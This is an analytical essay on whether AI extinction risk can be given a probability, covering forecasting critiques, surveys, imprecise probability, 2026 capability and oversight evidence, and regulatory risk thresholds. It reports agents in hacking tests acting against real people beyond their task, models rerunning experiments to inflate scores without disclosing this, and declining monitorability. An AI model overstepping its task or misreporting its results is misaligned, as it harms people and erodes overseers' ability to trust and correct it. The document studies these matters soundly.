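*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against these numbers in more detail than Hassabis has. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, deriving it from a theory or pointing to a good forecasting record. In their view, none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

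Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, though none ever has. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming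 that it matches the human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control it.

The remaining basis for a number is the forecaster's record. Correctly predicting many elections doesn't make someone credible on alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction is about as different from elections as alien landings are. A forecast of extinction by 2100 also can't be scored for most of a century, or at all if it comes true, because no one would be alive to do it.

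Even a very long record might not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the exact probability of an event. One reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scored higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Most of those forecasts are needed to offset the luck of having different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough under the first rule, but nobody has made even that many.

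Scoring rules can also push estimates up. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the usual rules reward her for reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half her higher value but fifty times her lower one.

This is a strong case, but it does not fully justify Hassabis's refusal to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these numbers in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They also accept that forecasts may help companies, and Hassabis was running one when he told Fridman that he had no number.

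They also find it hard to avoid judging probabilities themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their own limit for an optimist would apparently be around 0.015%.

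### The case for a number

People who build AGI, or allow others to build it, act as though the chance of catastrophe is low enough to accept. Their decision implies a limit on the risk they will accept, even if they never write one down. Hassabis's call for ten times the present research effort suggests that he thinks the risk is higher than one in a billion. Stating such judgments as numbers lets other people dispute them.

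Disagreements about a risk are easy to miss when people describe it in words. Two executives who both call the risk "non-zero" seem to agree. If one said 15% and the other 0.1%, they would have to explain why their estimates differed by a factor of 150, and might discover that one was thinking of this decade and the other of the next thousand years.

Numbers also make it possible to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Hassabis describes the risk as "probably non-negligible", and nobody can show that this is inconsistent with his timeline for AGI, because the phrase cannot be used in a calculation.

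None of this answers Hassabis's worry that a number would imply precision that is not there. But the chance can be given as a range instead of a single figure.

### What a range of 5% to 50% can express

In the standard mathematical account of belief, a person has one exact probability for every event. Critics, among them the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, developed a theory of imprecise probability for people whose evidence does not support an exact figure. The theory describes a person's belief about an event as the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves open. The lowest and highest values in the set are called the lower and upper probability.

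If Legg's two figures are the ends of such a set, the lower probability of extinction within a year of human-level AI is 5% and the upper probability is 50%.

The person's view can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold an exact figure between 5% and 50%. The person believes only what all the members agree on. They all agree that extinction is more likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (about 2%), but they disagree about whether it is more likely than rolling a six with one die (about 17%), so the person has no opinion on the second comparison.

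This is different from averaging. Someone who thinks every value between 5% and 50% is equally plausible, and averages them, does have an opinion about the die. They get 27.5% and behave exactly like a person who gave that figure from the start.

Although the range is wide, it excludes Nilsson's 0.01%, Littman's "epsilon", and the view that extinction within the year is more likely than not. But if Legg would also have considered 0.1%, as his "maybe" allows, the range excludes much less.

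Whether a range of estimates can settle a decision depends on how much the decision requires giving up. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but require giving up 1% of everything at stake. Every committee member would accept it, because even the most optimistic one puts the risk at 5%. If it required giving up 20%, the member who puts the risk at 50% would still accept it, but the member at 5% would refuse.

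The theory offers several rules for such cases, and they give different answers. A cautious rule evaluates each option using the probability in the range that gives it the worst expected result, so a person following it should pay. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so a person may either pay or refuse. Two people could therefore accept Legg's range, reason carefully and still make opposite choices.

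The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that permissive rules of this kind can let people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's range is also 5% to 50% for an event that people would survive, so that bets on it could be paid out. A friend offers to sell her a ticket for £20 that pays £100 if the event happens. She may refuse, because at 5% the ticket is worth only £5. The friend then offers to buy the same kind of ticket from her for £30. She may refuse again, because at 50% the ticket is worth £50. Accepting both offers would have made her £10 whether or not the event happened.

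Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that she should have considered the two offers together, which works if she knows both are coming. A laboratory making many separate safety decisions often will not know what the next one is, so Elga's objection has some practical force. It is a reason to narrow the range where the evidence allows, but a poor reason to claim an exact figure. Someone who picked 27.5% arbitrarily would avoid Elga's problem without knowing anything more about the risk.

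The theory also shows what is wrong with "non-zero" as a complete statement of belief. New evidence changes the odds of an event by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't)

Suppose researchers discover something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The bottom of Legg's range rises from 5% to about 17%, and the top rises from 50% to 80%. But if the starting range is everything between 0% and 100%, the range stays the same even though each figure within it rises. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Hassabis expects research to give him a better answer, so he must already have some narrower belief, which he doesn't reveal by calling the chance "non-zero".

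### What forecasters and researchers answer

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether argument could narrow the disagreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics.

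The participants first made their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams. Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the organisers paid people for predicting one another's forecasts accurately and for giving persuasive reasons. They counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it the best exercise of its kind, give these results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

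| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is far away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others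 were.

The format may be partly to blame. Several participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled slow written exchanges and hasty notes. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions properly.

The sample of experts was also biased. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

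The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in which 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, worked on the question together. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since been settled, so the two groups' accuracy can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of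 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

That does little to support the experts' views on extinction, because over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with opinions on long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters included both worried and relaxed people. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a good forecasting record would not carry over to extinction, and so far the results give no reason to think it does.

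A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), shows how strongly the wording can affect the answers. It collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different respondents received different versions of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

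| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

People who quote a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% are using the last version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

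The second row describes a narrower event than the first, so its median should not be higher, but it is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers rather than within any one person's. Describing a way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to believe.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament found a far larger effect in the general public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers gave examples such as the chance of dying from lightning and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' training may reduce this effect, but nobody has shown by how much.

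Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question among people who came to a talk at Harvard, which gives an idea of how much that can matter. Lack of interest can bias the results in the other direction, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

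More recent studies have broken the question into parts. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and a world where it can match or surpass the best humans. These are the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

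| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The event is far less severe than extinction, so these experts' figures for extinction should be lower. But the table is relevant to one of Hassabis's reasons for refusing to give a number, that nobody knows how fast AI will improve. Someone who shares the median expert's views and has no idea which of the two worlds is coming can still give a range for 2100, "between 2% and 10%".

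Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The 272 experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so it would be badly wrong to quote this result as a p(doom).

The studies show that informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction run from far below 1% to well above 10%, and that neither argument nor track records have yet narrowed the gap. They do not show how likely extinction is. Hassabis can fairly say that no estimate in that range has proved especially trustworthy, but not that nobody is able to answer the question.

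### How people read "non-zero" and "non-negligible"

Refusing to give a number would mislead people less if they all understood the words used instead the same way. Researchers have tested this mostly with the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns each one an official probability range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% and "very likely" as 90–100%.

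The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they took such terms to mean. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the answers matched the official ranges poorly, and showing people the ranges helped only slightly. People also gave figures that were too low for the high-probability terms and too high for the low-probability terms.

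Medicine has the same problem. In European drug leaflets, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pools earlier studies, finds that people take "rare" to mean about 10% on average, at least a hundred times the official figure. Individual answers varied widely.

People may each use a word fairly consistently and still mean different things by it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Context can also change the meaning, for instance when people already think an event is common.

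Numbers help if readers see them next to the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence services' probability terms. Some saw the official numerical range in brackets after the term, some had to click or move the mouse to see it, and others did not get it at all. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment in which 1,202 people understood ranges, with or without words, more consistently than words alone.

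These experiments tested terms that have official meanings. "Non-zero" and "non-negligible" have none, so readers have even less to guide them. In conversation, "non-zero" usually suggests a small chance, because a person who believed the chance was 60% would say so. A reader who treats "non-zero" like "rare" may think of 10%, while one used to engineering may think of one in a million.

Each reader has to decide what threshold "non-negligible" implies. Hassabis could largely fix this by adding a lower limit in brackets, such as "non-negligible (at least 1%)". He would not be claiming to know the size of the risk precisely, but readers could tell whether he disagrees with the superforecasters.

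The online table of p(doom) figures lists Hassabis as ">0%" and cites his Hard Fork interview. This is accurate, but it looks like a measurement, especially in a column of real estimates. Readers will probably place him near the bottom, next to LeCun's "<0.01%", even though LeCun's figure excludes almost every possible value and ">0%" excludes only zero. The entry also predates his more informative answer to Fridman, "probably non-negligible". "No estimate given" would describe his position better.

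### Whether timing is easier to forecast

Hassabis has said he has a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, meaning he gives some dates more weight than others. Nobody has built AGI before, so his complaint that too little is known seems to apply to the date too.

He can defend the difference, since forecasters can extrapolate from past AI progress but not from catastrophes so far. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasting milestones makes more sense than forecasting extinction, because milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

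But forecasts of timing have been less reliable than this suggests. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. When researchers were instead given years and asked for probabilities, the answer was 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for every *task* but 2116 for every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing.

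The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in 2025 disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

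Forecasters have also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the prediction, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Forecasts are of little use if the predicted date keeps moving back as time passes, though the evidence for this pattern comes from a small set of old predictions.

Legg is an exception. His central estimate for the arrival of AGI has stayed close to 2028 since about 2009, and he still gives even odds that it will arrive by then. AI researchers' combined forecast moved closer to his between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

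One of Legg's predictions missed by at least two years, though it had the direction of progress right. At the end of 2011 he predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in May 2022. It was a single network that captioned images, held conversations, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

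Legg's main forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, is still open and will be hard to score. Either outcome can only make a 50% forecast look better or worse than other people's, not prove it wrong. If AGI arrives by 2028, Legg's forecast will look five times as good as a 10% forecast. If it doesn't, the 10% forecast will look 1.8 times as good as his. People will also argue about whether AGI has arrived, especially because his 50% now refers to "minimal AGI", which may be an easier target than the human-level AI he discussed with Kruel.

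Estimating the chance of catastrophe therefore differs in degree from estimating when AGI will arrive. Hassabis has a good reason to give a wider range for catastrophe, but a weaker reason to give no range at all.

Legg's extinction figures will be even harder to score than his dates, although they cover only one year. If people are still here a year after human-level AI arrives, that outcome will have had a 95% chance under his lower figure and a 50% chance under his higher one, so it would favour the lower figure by less than two to one.

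## What has been learned about capability, speed and control

When Hassabis told Fridman in July 2025 that he had no number for the probability of catastrophe, he said nobody knew what AI systems would be able to do, how fast they would take off or how controllable they would be. Seventeen months later, people know much more about each. AI has become more capable than most forecasters expected, and it is improving faster. The evidence on control is mixed but discouraging on balance.

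### What the systems can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 systems, finds that AI matches or surpasses human experts in a growing number of fields.

AI has also become much better at reproducing other people's research results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this skill on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, the best of them scored about as high as the test allows.

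In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress. A reasonable estimate of what AI will be able to do by a given date should therefore be higher than theirs.

It is less clear how much higher capability is, because tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, and much real work has none. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. The DeepMind Institute's directors had this unevenness in mind when they said that present systems fall short of AGI.

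Skill at hacking matters more than skill at office work for judging the danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper uses an attack on critical infrastructure as its example of misuse, and a system that can break into networks is also harder to contain. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

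A lead of only seven months was enough to catch businesses and governments unprepared. In May, Hassabis called the episode "probably a good warning shot across the bow", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. In December 2025, he had given a range of five to ten years.

The hacking results should raise estimates of severe harm more than estimates of extinction, because even a very successful attack on a country's power grid would leave most of humanity alive.

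### How fast they are improving

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development its models were already doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each laboratory report how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured AI's share of the work by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, sorting them into categories, and rating each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

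By August, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated in or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude to research how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model to assign the ratings, so the exact percentage is somewhat doubtful. But if Anthropic used the same method throughout, the rise is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings.

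*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI's researchers. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after the researchers excluded inflated results and allowed for the fact that Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

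Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper did better but still fell short, so models seem to have trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one invention and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

The two findings are compatible. Much of a laboratory's work is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a model can lead a quarter of that without being able to invent a new method. The Decoder reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's internal tests. Claude Opus 4 sped up training code by an average factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by about 52 a year later. The gain in research judgement was smaller. In 129 cases where Anthropic's researchers had taken a poor detour, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model six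 months older. Because Anthropic chose only cases where people had gone wrong, the test can't show whether the model has better judgement overall than the researchers do.

The best evidence on the overall pace of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

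METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Globaia, METR thinks the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, since AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

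Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress had already accelerated in April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster. Multiplying that speed-up by METR's two estimates gives a present pace of 2.7 to 3.6 times the one before April 2024. The calculation is rough because the two groups used different sets of models and slightly different indexes.

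Staff productivity is a poor guide to this pace. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's claim that its staff would need roughly ten times the observed boost before overall progress doubled. The post's guess was that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. METR's later estimate fits that guess better than Anthropic's claim, unless AI's help to Anthropic's staff grew enormously in half a year.

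In May, Hassabis described the situation as "soft self-improvement": coding agents make engineers much more productive, but the systems do not yet get better on their own. METR's findings support this description. They also bear on Legg's 2011 remark to Kruel that a machine's improvement of itself "could be very fast, could be impossible". AI now plainly helps to improve AI, so "impossible" looks less likely than it did. Whether it will be "very fast" depends on whether better tools raise the pace only once or each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The 2025 paper described the second, runaway case as plausible, but a single year cannot show which will happen.

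A reasonable person should therefore think it more likely than in 2025 that the interval between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them will be short. But the measurements are getting worse as they become more important. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

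### How well people can control them

AISI also checks how easily people can oversee the models it tests before release. In AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an AI agent "monitorable" to the extent that overseers can catch it doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

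Legg's 2023 proposal relied on people being able to read and check a machine's reasoning, so it would work less well if less of that reasoning were visible.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and that this is why oversight matters so much. The institute had evidence of this from its own hacking tests. In August it reported that AI agents in one of them had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

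Hassabis was referring to incidents like these when he spoke of "early warning shots" in Dublin. The News International quotes him as saying that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which cites Reuters, mentions a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reports his warning that future consequences can't be judged from present ones.

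He argues that the damage has been small because the systems are weak, not because people have them under control. If so, the same failure in a stronger system would do more harm. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that security will not improve as fast as the systems do, and Hassabis made his forecast conditional on that. If companies spent 2027 securing their networks, a year without serious damage would not prove him wrong.

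In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a more hopeful possibility, that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. But the harder models are to monitor, the harder it is to confirm that they are safer, because a model that behaves well in every test might have good values or might have problems that its overseers can no longer see.

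People can check little of this directly, judging by Anthropic's own figures. According to IT之家, AI agents at the company made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000, or over 20,000 actions. A different monitor flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review around 50 of them. The low blocking rate is encouraging only if the first monitor catches most of the actions it should block.

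In Epoch AI's test, both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups included little or no mention of this. This is a concern because Google DeepMind's plan relies on AI to do much of the safety research if progress speeds up. If people have to check every result themselves, safety research will speed up much less.

On balance, the evidence on control should raise an estimate of the danger, though by less than the headlines suggest. AISI's finding concerns people's ability to notice misbehaviour and does not show that misbehaviour is becoming more common. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) judges that capability has advanced faster than several of the practices people use to manage the risk, and the evidence from Anthropic does not contradict that.

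### Why none of this converts into a probability of extinction

Several steps lie between a more capable AI and the death of everyone, and the evidence of 2026 concerns only the early ones. For extinction through loss of control, the chain looks roughly like this:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(people lose control, given AGI) × P(everyone dies, given that they lose control)

Someone who put these three probabilities at 50%, 20% and 30% in 2025 would get 3%. If the events of 2026 led them to raise the first to 75% and the second to 30%, the result would rise to about 6.8%. A colleague might agree with them about every benchmark, hack and monitoring result, but think an AI that had escaped control would have little reason to kill everybody, and put the last figure at 3%. The colleague's result would be about 0.7%. The two results can differ by a factor of ten because no experiment so far has provided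 much evidence about the last step.

Legg's two figures are conditional on human-level AI already existing, so evidence that it will arrive sooner barely changes them. Evidence about self-improvement and control, however, is relevant to them.

Even there, the size of the change is a matter of judgement. It depends on how much more likely the evidence was if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and overseers might find models harder to monitor in either case. Suppose oversight had a 90% chance of weakening by 2026 if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises Legg's 5% to about 7% and his 50% to 60%. Nobody has measured the 90% or the 60%, so the update is as vague as the original guess.

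### Which observations would count most

Some future findings would have a much larger effect, such as an AI system matching an important human invention in AI research without help and without having seen it. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test, and success across several inventions would show that AI can supply the ideas as well as the labour. That is directly relevant to Legg's one-year window, because the fastest routes to catastrophe involve a rapid advance beyond human level.

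The trend in METR's estimate would be almost as useful. If the pace stays near twice the old rate for another year or two, better tools have probably given research a one-time boost. If it rises to three and then five times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, the runaway case becomes much more likely. To follow this trend, the public needs better access to the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. Comparable figures from Google DeepMind would also help, because METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

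On control, the finding to watch for is a model that pursues a long-term goal its developers did not intend across many unrelated tasks. The 2025 paper reported no such goal, and a clear case in an advanced model would rule out the low end of its range, "very unlikely to plausible". It would be reassuring if a method that reliably finds such goals when researchers plant them found none in the most capable models. Axios's two trends suggest why good behaviour in ordinary tests is weaker evidence.

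AI incidents could eventually give forecasters the series of small catastrophes they lack. A full public record of these incidents, with the damage each one did and how long people took to regain control, might let forecasters extrapolate to larger catastrophes, as scientists do from small asteroid impacts to large ones. The extrapolation would be much less reliable for AI because AI systems, unlike asteroids, change every few months. The time taken to regain control may be the most informative part of the record. An incident that did little damage but took weeks to stop would be more worrying than a very damaging one that people stopped in an hour.

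## What a "non-negligible" risk justifies doing

Calling a risk non-negligible commits a person to doing something about it, but not to any particular response. Hassabis wants much more research on the dangers of AGI, but he also wants to continue building it. Someone else could agree that the risk is non-negligible and conclude that everybody should stop building AGI.

### How regulators set the thresholds

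Safety regulators faced this problem long before AI. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Many experts thought such figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. HSE published them anyway in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

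HSE began with risks that people already run. Lightning kills about one person in ten million each year, and HSE counts this as negligible because it leads people to take only a few simple precautions. Gas fires and explosions at home kill about one in a million each year. Someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has about a one in a hundred chance of dying from it each year.

In later guidance, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator sorts risks into three regions. These are the approximate boundaries for members of the public:

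| Region | Yearly risk of death | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | People may run the risk for the sake of its benefits, but must keep it as low as reasonably practicable |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |

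For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. The public's limit is stricter because other people impose the risk on them.

HSE says that tolerating a risk means "we do not regard it as negligible". People tolerate such a risk to get some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. A non-negligible risk can therefore be either tolerable or unacceptable, so Hassabis's word excludes only the top row of the table.

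Estimates of extinction from AI can be placed on this scale by spreading each one evenly over the years it covers:

| Estimate | Average risk per year | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson: 0.01% this century | About 1 in 900,000 | On the edge of broadly acceptable |
| Superforecasters' median: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable |
| AI experts' median: 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
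| Hinton: 10% to 20% within three decades | 1 in 300 to 1 in 150 | Unacceptable |

The experts' 3% is about four times the highest risk that HSE would normally let a factory impose on its neighbours. The superforecasters' estimate, which people often quote as reassuring, is still about fifty times the level at which a risk is small enough to ignore.

The comparison is rough. If most of the danger comes after AGI, spreading the risk evenly across years overstates it this year and understates it later. HSE also set these limits for one person's chance of dying, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once and prevent all later generations. HSE recognises that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", so its ordinary limits are probably too lenient for extinction.

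Another way to compare the estimates is by expected deaths, which are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from all causes (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which gives a sense of scale:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Ordinary deaths take this long to reach the same number |
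|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 5 days |
| 1% | 83 million | 16 months |
| 10% | 830 million | 13 years |

A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million deaths on average, although in practice either everyone dies or nobody does. The average is useful for judging precautions. A precaution that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.3 million lives on average, not counting people born later.

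### Hassabis's case for cautious optimism

Hassabis's case for cautious optimism in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview rests on five premises:

1. AGI could bring enormous benefits.
2. It could also destroy civilisation.
3. Nobody knows how the systems will turn out.
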